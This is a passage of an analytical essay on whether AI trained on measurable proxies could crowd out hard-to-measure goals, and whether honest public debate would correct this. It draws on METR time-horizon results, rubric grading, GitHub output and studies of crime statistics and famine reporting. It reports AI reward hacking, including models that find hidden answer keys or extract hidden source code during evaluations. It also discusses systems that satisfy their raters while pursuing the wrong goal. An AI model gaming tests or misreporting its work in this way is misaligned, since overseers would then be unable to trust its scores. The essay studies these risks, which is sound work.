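### Whether a more capable system could pursue vague goals

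Tobias Baumann thought the preference for measurable goals was a limitation of current methods, and that a system with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure, just as people do. Ngo similarly argued that people can learn from very few examples and follow vague instructions, so the more general AI becomes, the easier it should be to train it towards a vague target. Christiano granted Baumann's point, but thought that getting past the preference would in a real sense require solving alignment. A system could understand a goal without having it, just as a teacher with a bonus for test scores may know exactly what a good education is and still drill her pupils for the test.

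Jan Kulveit, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested that the gap might be smaller than it looks, because human values may be a combination of easily measured goals and complicated models of the world. For example, a father may have a fairly simple goal, that his daughter doesn't get hurt. The hard part is mostly knowing which roads, friends and illnesses are dangerous. An AI system with the same goal and a better model of the dangers could protect her better than he can. But the father also wants her to grow up independent, and a system that aimed only at preventing injuries would keep her indoors. Kulveit said that he didn't know whether his suggestion was true, and that even if it was, the easily measured goals might stop representing human values as AI systems grew more powerful.

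### What a system learns from its scores

Ngo first read the story as being about narrow systems that can find solutions only by trial and error. Christiano told him that he meant systems with a detailed understanding of the world, and that people are the ones who work by trial and error. They don't understand how the systems work, so they keep whichever ones get good results. Ngo later added a note to his critique saying that he seemed to have misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed that part. He still disagreed with Christiano about what a system learns when people choose it this way.

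Ngo points out that reducing reported crime over the next ten minutes has almost nothing to do with reducing it over ten years, and that developers can't run enough ten-year trials to train a system on them. He expects developers to train the system on a great many shorter tasks, each described in words, until it learns to follow instructions in general. They could then give it a ten-year task. If this works, measurable goals have no special advantage, because "prevent crime" is as easy to say as "reduce reported crime".

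He also distinguished the feedback developers use to train a system from the feedback people use to judge it after release. Training feedback has to be very cheap because developers need so much of it. People have to judge a released system only once, so they can spend far more on it. Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines in which thousands of people would work for years on the effects of the most powerful systems. One commenter guessed that feedback after release could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as training feedback. For a policing system, the training score might be the number of crimes reported in a simulated week, while the evidence after release might include hospital records and a ten-year study by criminologists. A system that had never trained on such a study would not have learned to game it.

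Christiano replied that training could equally produce a system that does whatever the person giving the instruction would rate highly. Both kinds of system would behave alike on nearly all the training tasks. Where they differed, the system aiming for high ratings would score better, because training rewards high ratings. It would also look good in later checks, so developers could not tell the two apart by testing. He asked Ngo to imagine that developers train on people's verdicts after a week, check the result against their verdicts after a year, and really care about their verdicts after a century. Even in this case, which he considered much easier than the real one, he saw a significant chance that the systems would look good for a year and go wrong later.

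He also expected the two kinds of feedback to be closer than Ngo thought. Developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans, and they would design their training to do well in any later checks. If a method already works for tasks lasting from a second to a month, extending it to two years is a comparatively small step.

Ngo answered that people can't steer systems very far by picking the ones with the best long-term results, because twenty years allow only twenty rounds of year-long trials. He thought deliberate design and quick experiments would matter much more. In training, a system constantly works from human instructions but may never observe its own score, so he found it more natural for its goals to form around what people intend. Early on, it would also be too weak to fool anyone. Christiano thought language models were already responding to quirks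 in how people rated them.

By the end, Ngo said he was much more sympathetic to the argument than he had been when he misread it. Christiano wasn't sure they differed much on the probabilities. He put the chance that a serious effort would produce a system with the intended goals at no less than 25 or 50 per cent and no more than 50 or 75 per cent.

Christiano showed that we can't tell from good scores which goal a system has learned, but his argument applies only if the system can satisfy judges it has never encountered. Ngo pointed out that a system would need a rather specific motive to do this. If a policing system has learned only to please the official who rates it each week, the criminologists' study should expose it, and Ngo expected society to stop a harm once it was that obvious. But the city would already have had ten years of bad policing, so unless the system can also satisfy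 the criminologists, the main danger is that people learn the truth too late.

### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

The best-known measure of AI progress covers only tasks that a program can score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that time horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR warned that automatic scoring makes its tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. Lee adds that people at work may disagree about whether somebody has done a task well.

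In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When they had to design new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

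These results fit Christiano's premise, but they show only that a gap exists. To know whether it is widening, we would need to compare progress on both kinds of task over time. One comparison counts against him. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents on jobs from freelance websites, such as producing a 3D rendering. IT Brew reports that the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them a year ago, whereas the leading models now do passable work on about a fifth. That is an eightfold rise on jobs without a simple right answer. But a client can judge a rendering the same afternoon, so the rise is weak evidence about goals whose results take years to appear.

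### Turning judgement into a checklist

Developers also try to make training feedback cheap for tasks that have no checkable answer. In one method, experts write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a second AI model grades each attempt against it. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give three points for advising urgent care and two for asking about other medicines, and subtract four for recommending a dangerous dose, with the total used as the reward. The experts' time is expensive, but they write the rubric only once, and the grader can apply it to thousands of attempts. Developers can also skip the rubric and have the grader pick the better of two answers.

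A rubric should work well when experts agree on what a good answer contains and a grader can find those things in the text. But a rubric for medical advice can't include whether the patient recovers. It is also an incomplete proxy, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies to it. If nothing in the rubric rewards brevity, training will favour answers that cover every listed point but are too long for a frightened patient to read. The experts can add a criterion for brevity and then look for the next omission. This may go quite well for medical advice, where doctors can read a sample of answers and see what has gone wrong. It is harder to imagine this working for advice on how to live, because experts would disagree about what the rubric should contain.

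Some criteria, such as whether an explanation is clear or an argument is sound, also require judgement from the grader. In METR's test with philosophical arguments, models did a grader's job and did it less well than people. A grader can still be useful if its mistakes are random, because they largely cancel out over thousands of attempts and training still moves in the right direction. But a grader that consistently scores confident answers higher will train a system to be confident, however many attempts it grades.

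Where rubrics work, they weaken Christiano's premise, because they make a goal that used to need expert judgement almost as easy to train on as a coding test. They also weaken one of Ngo's reasons for optimism, which was that later checks would be independent of the training. If a hospital's quality standards become the training rubric, the hospital learns much less from a good result on those standards than it would have before.

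### High scores without the work

Reward hacking, where an AI model takes illegitimate shortcuts to raise its score, can make even the scores that are easiest to measure unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure how often models do this, for example by finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew reports rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3, 75 per cent for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 per cent for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, first noticed the problem in freelance jobs given to AI agents, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

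In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended on how METR scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table gives the three estimates.

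| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It also noted that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but said this had not changed its conclusions. Although software tasks are among the easiest to score, the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Training on scores has therefore made high scores easier to reach, which doesn't always make the measured goal easier to reach.

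The cheating fits Christiano's picture better than Ngo's, because a system that had simply learned to follow instructions would not use methods that the task forbids. But Mazeika told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, and METR also believes that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. So the models have learned to follow instructions to some extent. The spread in cheating rates, from 11 to 78 per cent, also suggests that training on scores does not inevitably lead to a high rate of cheating.

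### More code, but not more use

Software development lets us compare what AI produces with what reaches people. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study covered three generations of AI tools: programs that suggest code as a developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption, many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

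The table shows the combined effect of all three generations. A commit is a set of changes that a developer records together, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage | Output as a multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
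| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. AI tools may write wordier code, which would inflate the number of lines but wouldn't explain this difference. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so even an unlimited supply of code would produce only a limited increase in finished software.

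Demirer and colleagues found even less change among users. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The researchers can't tell which from their data. They can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they leave out software that companies build for their own use.

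The study shows that output can grow enormously at the stage where AI is strongest while the final result hardly changes. This gap may shrink, since agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72 per cent but commits by only 34 per cent, which suggests that AI is starting to take over later stages. The study doesn't compare measurable goals with unmeasurable ones, because releases and downloads are as easy to count as lines of code.

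The human bottleneck may work against crowding out. If finished software needs both code and careful review, a good reviewer becomes more valuable as code becomes easier to produce. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes a similar case, in which two kinds of work support each other, though here the help comes from a machine. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that Demirer advises companies to move people and money to the later stages, including releasing and maintaining products. That would direct more effort to work that needs judgement. But a company has to look at its releases to see the need for this change. If it judges its developers by their commits, it will see output nearly triple and have no reason to move anyone.

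## Would an honest public debate notice the loss and correct it?

Even if a company misjudges its own developers, its customers and rivals can see what it releases, and researchers can compare it with other firms. A whole society has many more observers. Several readers of Christiano's story expected these observers to notice the damage in time and repair it, and the readers' case is stronger if nobody can manipulate the observers.

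### The case for recovery

Ngo started from the expectation that a new technology will normally do much more good than harm, and that people will usually stop any use that is bad for humanity. He admitted that the second is less reliable, because plenty of seemingly harmful uses continue. But the harm in Christiano's story would be greater than any before it, so Ngo expected unprecedented support for stopping it. He pointed out that governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller risks.

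He also asked how a policing system could keep surveys and studies from revealing that the police were failing. It would have to deliberately plan to suppress the research and overcome people's objections, which seemed to him well beyond chasing a simple score. Honest public debate would rule that plan out. Ngo expected people to see more of the economy than they do now, because today's planners can't observe many of the things that matter, while automation would let them track far more and analyse it with machine learning. People might well be confused about parts of such an economy, but for Christiano to be right, they would have to be so confused that they missed a disaster.

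These arguments come from the part of the critique that Ngo later qualified, but most of them don't depend on his misreading of how the AI systems reason.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah said he somewhat expected people to solve this slow failure by default. To him, the story seemed to assume that human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, while people could use increasingly capable AI systems to improve it. A city councillor without time to read a 400-page audit could ask an AI system which three assumptions matter most and how the conclusion would change if each were wrong. But helping someone understand an audit is itself a hard-to-measure goal. An honest assistant won't mislead the councillor, but it may be much better at checking the audit's sums than at judging whether the auditors asked the right questions.

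Carl Shulman argued that a society could not keep only partial control of its AI for long. If people had fairly aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage from things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one extreme or the other, though he could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's stay under human control.

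The commenter SoerenMind tended to agree about the extremes but doubted the route to the good extreme. When people ask a partly aligned system to improve alignment, it might aim at the wrong thing, just as it does on other tasks. The plan could work if people could check the system's solutions, but then supervising AI would have been relatively easy all along. Shulman's recovery therefore requires people to be able to recognise a good repair.

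Christiano himself answered that people might try hard and still fail. When a commenter asked why they couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems, he said the problem might be too difficult or the effort too poor. He thought that if the world had spent a billion dollars a year on alignment at the time, it could plausibly have produced a mess of irrelevant work and noise, with important progress still very slow. He also expected events to speed up so much that serious investment might begin only five to ten years before the end. The academic disciplines that Ngo hoped would study deployed AI could suffer from both problems even if every researcher were honest.

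Ngo's view of voters also weakens his optimism. He doubted that they would push politicians to chase metrics ruthlessly, since he would be happy if they scrutinised laws at all. Voters this inattentive put little pressure on lawmakers to look good on metrics, but they are also slow to notice when a law does harm.

### The computer's diet

One sceptic on LessWrong thought history gave reason for calm, and cited the mathematician George Dantzig as an example. In 1947 Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the largest or smallest possible total within a set of limits. He later used it to plan his own meals, as he described in his essay *The Diet Problem* (1990), which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length.

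In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor advised him to lose weight. Dantzig used a computer and data on more than 500 foods to find the diet of fewer than 1,500 calories a day that would make him feel fullest. He measured fullness by the weight of each food minus its water. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. After he removed vinegar, the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. At breakfast he dissolved four in hot water and had to spit out the brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much.

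When Dantzig limited the cubes, the computer's next diet included two pounds of bran a day. When he limited the bran, it included two pounds of molasses. His wife, Anne, then took over and planned a diet for him, using some good ideas she had found in the computer's menus. He lost 22 pounds.

The sceptic concluded that people try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it doesn't work, and stop using it there. People seem to have used computers mostly for problems they wanted solved, though someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people forget love, honour and justice. One reply was that early programs only gave advice, which people could ignore, so trying them carried almost no risk. The systems in Christiano's story act with some independence and may do something unexpected before anyone realises.

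Dantzig could also judge the answers without the computer. He knew that nobody can drink 500 gallons of vinegar, and when he was less sure about the bouillon, he tasted it and found out. He was also going to eat the food himself, which his colleague Ray Fulkerson found crazy because, he said, people solved such models to get schedules "for others to follow, not for ourselves." When others have to follow the schedule, somebody must pass their complaints on to the person who sets the limits. Honest debate makes that possible but doesn't ensure that anyone listens.

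A less absurd mistake could have got past both Dantzig and his wife. The first large test of his method used data from the economist George Stigler, who in 1945 had looked for the cheapest healthy diet. Stigler worked from an official list of nine nutritional requirements, although he thought the body needed about thirteen minerals, perhaps half as many vitamins, about ten amino acids and probably other things that nobody had discovered. If the computer had proposed ordinary meals that lacked an undiscovered nutrient, Dantzig would have enjoyed them and his doctor would have approved. Months later he might have fallen ill with symptoms that had many possible causes. As people add limits to rule out each absurd answer, more of the remaining mistakes are ones that nobody can recognise by looking.

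### Four steps in one city

Suppose a city uses AI to schedule the carers who visit old people at home, judges the system by how many visits take place on time, and publishes everything it knows. Punctuality improves, but the visits get shorter, the carers change from day to day, and over several years more clients become depressed.

Honesty helps most with detecting the harm. Clients can complain, carers can describe what they see, and nobody buries their reports. But if no one asked about depression before the system arrived, there is no earlier figure for comparison. Nor do people complain about benefits they missed, such as the friendships clients might have formed if the city had used the same technology to give them longer visits. On LessWrong, one commenter imagined a mild version of Christiano's scenario in which everyone alive leads a great life but people have little control over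 the future. He had described the scenario to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them pictured it this way. They still found it convincing as a world where daily life gets worse. So even attentive, honest observers may disagree about which symptoms to look for.

Tracing the cause is harder, because clients may also be depressed about illness, bereavement or a club that closed. Researchers could compare clients under the new system with clients under the old one. If the share with depression rises from 20 to 30 per cent, a study with about 300 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If it rises only from 20 to 21 per cent, the study needs about 26,000 people in each group for the same chance. If every city has adopted the system, researchers have no one to compare its clients with. Demirer and colleagues had a similar problem when they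 looked for developers who weren't using AI. Honest researchers can then only say that they don't know, which gives the city no reason to act.

People then have to agree on a remedy. Honest debate removes false claims about what the system does, but people can still disagree about what matters. Shorter visits may let the city help more people, and some clients would rather have a punctual carer than a talkative one. Finally, people have to act, and honesty helps with this mainly by showing voters who signed the contract and who could change it.

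Correction fails if any of these steps fails. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success in a given year, all four would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time. But an open society can try again, and after five such years the chance that it has corrected the harm is about 93 per cent. This is a good argument for the optimists as long as earlier failures don't affect the chance of success. If the city has no earlier figures on depression this year, it won't have them next year either, so five attempts may be little better than one.

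### Famine and chronic hunger

In the best-known argument for the power of honest reporting, the economist Amartya Sen argued that major famines don't happen in working democracies with a free press. Newspapers report the hunger early, and a government that faces critics and elections risks losing power if it ignores the reports. Since independence in 1947, India has had no famine on the scale of the Bengal famine of 1943. In China, which had no free press or opposition to raise the alarm, the famine of 1958 to 1961 killed about 30 million people by one common estimate.

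Jean Drèze and Sen (1989) also showed how much the same free press had left uncorrected. In the 1980s, about 12 in every 1,000 people died each year in India, compared with 7 in China. In a population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Every eight years or so, India lost more people to its higher ordinary death rate than China had lost in the famine. Chronic hunger and poor health care were publicly known in India, but they produced no single event that the government had to respond to.

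Critics of Sen's claim about famine point to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, where the authorities declared a famine and researchers still dispute how many people died, and to Niger, which had an elected government during its hunger crisis of 2005. Whether these cases count against the claim depends partly on how many deaths make a famine. The comparison of India with China is also, by itself, weak evidence about the press, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

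In a 2002 study, the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess measured how much the governments of 16 Indian states increased public food distribution when harvests fell between 1958 and 1992. In a state with typical newspaper circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with a rise of about 1 per cent in food distribution. In a state with higher circulation than three-quarters of the others, the rise was more than 2 per cent. Governments also responded more where elections made them more accountable.

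This is better evidence that newspapers matter, since all the states belonged to one democracy. States with many newspapers may still have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study covers responses to failed harvests and floods, so it supports Sen's claim about sudden shortages but doesn't address chronic hunger.

### Disasters that compete for attention

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a teenager shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. The evening broadcasts had covered a storm of similar size a year earlier, when there was less other news, and two days later the US ambassador had declared it a disaster, which released aid.

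Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether such pairs were coincidences, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would have been misleading. They looked instead at whether a disaster happened during the Olympic Games and how many minutes the networks gave to their three leading items in the following weeks. Neither should affect how much help the victims need.

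When the three leading news items took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. A disaster in the busiest period for news had to kill almost six times as many as one in the quietest. That figure follows from estimates that the busiest period lowered the chance of relief by about 8 percentage points and that a tenfold rise in deaths raised it by about 10.

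Coverage mattered most for borderline disasters, which the networks would report only when little else was happening. For these, it raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Across all disasters, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points. Eisensee and Strömberg could not determine exactly how coverage led to aid. Viewers may have asked for it, or officials may have wanted good publicity. Nothing in their results requires anyone to have lied, since a truthful half-hour broadcast could leave out a disaster for lack of time.

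The networks also preferred some kinds of disaster to others.

| Type of disaster | Share covered by US network news | Average deaths per disaster | Share that received US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | about 30% | 1,522 | 21% |
| Volcano | about 30% | 853 | 27% |
| Drought | under 5% | 18,657 | 30% |
| Food shortage | under 5% | 4,293 | 13% |
| Epidemic | under 5% | 249 | 12% |

Sen argued that the media favour famines over chronic hunger because famines are more dramatic. Eisensee and Strömberg add that famines are among the least newsworthy natural disasters. They estimate that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. That number can't be taken literally, because it comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond any real case. The average volcanic disaster in their data killed 853 people, so an equally newsworthy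 food shortage would have to kill about 33 million, but the deadliest disaster in the data killed 1.3 million. Even a much smaller bias could still be very large.

Droughts rarely made the evening news, yet they received relief more often than earthquakes did. They were also far deadlier, and US officials abroad had other ways of learning about them. So a government can respond to a slow disaster that gets little television coverage if someone else has the job of watching for it.

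Coverage also depended on what kind of harm people suffered. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by about 10 percentage points, but ten times as many people injured, homeless or in need of help raised it by only 3. The two increases had about the same effect on relief. This matters for Christiano's story, in which many people might be somewhat worse off without any of them dying.

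The preference extends beyond American television in the last century. Fetzer and Garg (2025) tracked how 466 news sources in 123 countries covered disasters abroad, using 135 million articles published since 2016. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received much of the attention, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures received less. Speed alone can't explain this, because a flood can arrive as suddenly as a wildfire. Here too, coverage was strongly related to how many people a disaster killed.

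### From hunger to proxies

These studies suggest that honest reporting helps people respond to sudden, visible harm, but helps much less when harm is slow and spread out. In some ways, the comparison is too harsh on the societies in Christiano's story. American voters know almost nothing about a storm in India except what they learn from the news, but the people in his story would be living with the damage. The families of depressed clients, for example, can see that something is wrong without a news report. For this reason, Eisensee and Strömberg think the media may influence foreign policy more than domestic policy.

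In other ways, the comparison with famine is too optimistic. Everybody knows that food relieves hunger, so a government that notices a famine needs to do little more to find the cause. The families know that a parent is depressed, but they may not connect the depression with a scheduling system, and they can't tell from what they see at home whether other cities have the same problem.

People do sometimes correct slow harms. In 1974, two chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on a treaty to limit those gases in 1987. Ordinary citizens couldn't have felt the loss of ozone, but scientists were measuring it and could trace it to particular chemicals. Two years before the treaty, they had also found a hole over Antarctica, which gave the harm a visible sign. A loss spread over friendship,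 independence and trust in courts may never produce such a sign.

AI could help by tracking what people overlook. A half-hour broadcast has to drop one story to make room for another, but software can follow every story at once. Researchers can already measure what the press neglects across more than a hundred countries, and a public monitor could also rank problems by how many people they affect. Somebody would still have to collect the data, and readers would have time for only the first few items on the list.

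Forecasts might also help people notice a slow harm earlier. If a reliable forecaster predicted that a third of the city's clients would be depressed within ten years, the council would have something definite to discuss today. But people would have to wait ten years to learn whether the forecaster was reliable, so AI forecasting may improve fastest on questions with quick answers. The city could instead ask for forecasts of next year's hospital admissions for depression and trust the forecasters who do well. That would only show which of them are good at predicting admissions, though, and most people who are depressed never go to hospital.

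## What happened when open societies managed by crime figures, test scores, satisfaction ratings and profit?

Police forces, schools, hospitals and nursing homes in open societies have worked towards measurable goals for decades, while journalists, researchers and voters were free to object. Their record is the closest we have to a test of whether an honest public notices and corrects the crowding out of unmeasured goals. The test is imperfect because some people falsified the numbers, which the assumption of honest debate rules out. But many others only shifted their effort to what was measured, which is compatible with that assumption.

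### Crime figures in England and Wales

England and Wales measure crime in two ways. Police forces count the offences they record, and interviewers ask a sample of residents, now about 31,000 a year, which crimes they have suffered in the past twelve months and whether the police learned of them. Because victims answer the interviewers directly, the survey can pick up a burglary that an officer left out of the police records.

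The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains how to compare police records with the survey of victims. If victims say ten crimes reached the police and the police recorded eight, the ratio is 0.8. For robbery, the ratio fell from 0.65 in 2002–03 to 0.50 in 2011–12. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the ratio for all comparable crimes fell gradually between 2004 and 2013, which it took as a sign that forces were following the recording rules less closely. During these years, ministers and then chief constables set targets for reducing crime, and a programme of outside audits ended in about 2007. Full Fact's *Q&A* noted that recorded crime had fallen twice as much since 2006–07 as similar crimes in the survey.

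Specialists already knew that police records were unreliable. According to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Crime Statistics*, researchers had been showing for at least fifty years that what the police record depends on how they see their own job. But it was James Patrick, a police constable in London, who prompted a parliamentary inquiry in 2013. In January 2014, while the inquiry was still under way, the UK Statistics Authority removed the "National Statistics" label, which marks official figures as trustworthy, from police crime figures.

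UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) reports that a committee of MPs found strong evidence that police forces under-recorded crime, particularly sexual crime. The MPs said that numerical targets gave officers a reason to do it, and criticised the Home Office, the Office for National Statistics and the Statistics Authority for being "far too passive". James Patrick, a police whistleblower, said that the Metropolitan Police had forced him to resign. The MPs still didn't know how large the problem was. Professor Stephen Shute told them at a hearing that nobody had hard evidence, although the gap between police records and the Crime Survey for England and Wales gave some indication.

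The police inspectorate, then called HMIC, checked a sample of 6,880 reported crimes against police records. HMIC's *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014) estimated that forces failed to record 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year, including 33 per cent of violent crimes and 26 per cent of sexual offences. Forces can also cancel a recorded crime if they later find that no crime took place. Of 3,246 such decisions, 664 were wrong, including more than 200 that concerned rape.

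The victims of these crimes lost an investigation and often the support that comes with one. It is less clear whether anyone lied to them or to the public, as HMIC looked for dishonest manipulation and found "relatively little" hard evidence. It mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules, though some forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their decisions in the past. Public Sector Executive reports that in HMIC's survey of more than 17,000 officers and staff, 39 per cent of those who made recording decisions mentioned performance and other pressures.

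These explanations are compatible. An officer who doesn't know that he should record a threatening phone call will leave it out without being told to. His superintendent, who has to show that violence is falling, has little reason to correct him. Over several years, mistakes that raise the figure get noticed, while those that lower it persist. Under a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent, the published fall still misled people, because they would have been less reassured if they had known how many reports the police had dropped. But ONS also published the comparison with the survey, so a careful reader could have discovered the problem. The survey also showed independently that crime really was falling, and the committee accepted this.

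Another police target led officers to shift their effort without dishonesty. In the early 2000s the government wanted more "offences brought to justice", and a caution for a playground fight counted the same as a conviction for burglary. The easiest way to meet the target was to deal formally with minor offences by children. The number of children entering the justice system for the first time rose to about 110,000 in 2006–07. The government changed the target in 2008, and six years after the peak the number was below 30,000. Other policies also changed, so the target can't explain the whole fall. Every caution was genuine and every figure could be correct, but the police had spent time on playground fights that they could have spent on burglaries.

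### How far the correction went

After 2014 the inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, began regular audits, and the share of reported crimes that forces recorded rose from 80.5 per cent to 92.4 per cent by 2021–22. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025, puts it at 94.8 per cent for 2023–25, which still leaves about 285,000 crimes a year unrecorded. Individual forces recorded between 86.4 and 98.1 per cent. Forces failed to record about half of the crimes that they had closed as antisocial behaviour against a person.

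*The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, reports that nine forces considered outside inspections instrumental in the improvement, and that several rebuilt their recording systems after one. Some forces also separated the staff who record crime from the staff who monitor performance. But progress did not always last. Sussex Police recorded 94.6 per cent of reported crimes in 2016 and 85.6 per cent in the 2021–22 inspections. The regulator also warns that the latest results cannot be compared with earlier ones because the counting rules changed in 2023. HMICFRS compares them anyway but acknowledges that the new rules contributed to the improvement, so the rise to 94.8 per cent is less certain than the rise to 92.4 per cent.

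The victim survey supports the inspectorate's finding that forces had become much better at recording violence. ONS adjusted the ratio for violence to account for domestic abuse, crimes against children and people who suffer the same crime repeatedly, and the adjusted ratio rose from 0.51 in 2016 to 1.01 in 2020.

According to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the police recorded 5.2 million crimes in the year to March 2026, up from 3.6 million in the year to March 2015, and much of the rise came from better recording. A force that corrected its recording mistakes could therefore look as if it had lost control of crime. The Home Office's *The Government Response to the Thirteenth Report* (2014) said that people should welcome a rise caused by better recording, but they could only know that this was the cause because the survey showed no such increase.

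The survey also misses some crime, because it leaves out shops, care homes and students in halls of residence, and because people are reluctant to tell an interviewer that their partner hits them. The 2022–23 survey produced an estimate of about 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force when respondents typed their answers privately, but only 72,000 when they were asked face to face. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026) reports that only 48 per cent of the people selected now take part, although ONS believes this has had little effect on the estimates. The survey regained its accredited status in October 2024, but the police figures, which lost theirs more than twelve years ago, still haven't.

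### New York's weekly crime meetings

The New York Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994. Commanders met senior officers every week to review maps and figures for their precincts, and had to explain any increase in crime. Supporters credited the system with a large part of the city's fall in crime. It also gave each commander a strong personal interest in keeping their crime figures low.

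Evidence of falsification came from Adrian Schoolcraft, a Brooklyn police officer who secretly recorded his superiors. After he complained that his precinct was downgrading crimes and discouraging victims from filing reports, police officers took him from his home to a psychiatric ward in October 2009, where he stayed for six days. An internal investigation later confirmed many of his claims. The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers and found that many knew of crime reports being changed in ways they considered unethical. In 2013, nineteen years after CompStat began, a committee appointed by the police commissioner concluded that misclassification had appreciably affected some of the city's figures. Schoolcraft's case falls outside the assumption that debate stays honest, because the police suppressed his complaint.

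The fall in crime was still mostly real. In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), the legal scholar Franklin Zimring compared the police figures with records that the police didn't control. Health officials count killings from death certificates, and insurers count stolen cars because they pay for them. Both counts fell about as much as the police figures. The checks are weaker for assault and petty theft, because nobody else keeps a complete count and officers have more freedom to record a less serious offence.

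New York's police also visibly shifted their effort towards stopping and questioning people in the street, from about 97,000 stops in 2002 to more than 685,000 in 2011. Nearly nine in ten of those stopped in 2011 were neither arrested nor given a summons. The department published the totals, and residents of the neighbourhoods concerned already knew about the stops from experience. They lost the freedom to walk home without being searched, which CompStat did not measure. Campaigners sued, and in August 2013 a federal judge ruled that the police had carried out stops unconstitutionally, partly because commanders pressed for more of them. There were about 46,000 stops in 2014, and crime did not surge.

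Everybody could see this harm, and it was almost completely corrected, but that still took about a decade. It also depended on a court enforcing a right, which didn't require calculating whether the stops were worthwhile.

### Test scores under No Child Left Behind

No Child Left Behind, a US law of 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from about age eight to fourteen, and once more in high school. Every pupil was supposed to be proficient by 2014. Schools that repeatedly missed their yearly goals faced penalties, which could end in new management or closure.

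The law also required states to take part in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils. Schools gain nothing from a good result, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. The test can therefore show whether a rise in state test scores reflects wider learning, much as the victim survey can be used to check police crime figures.

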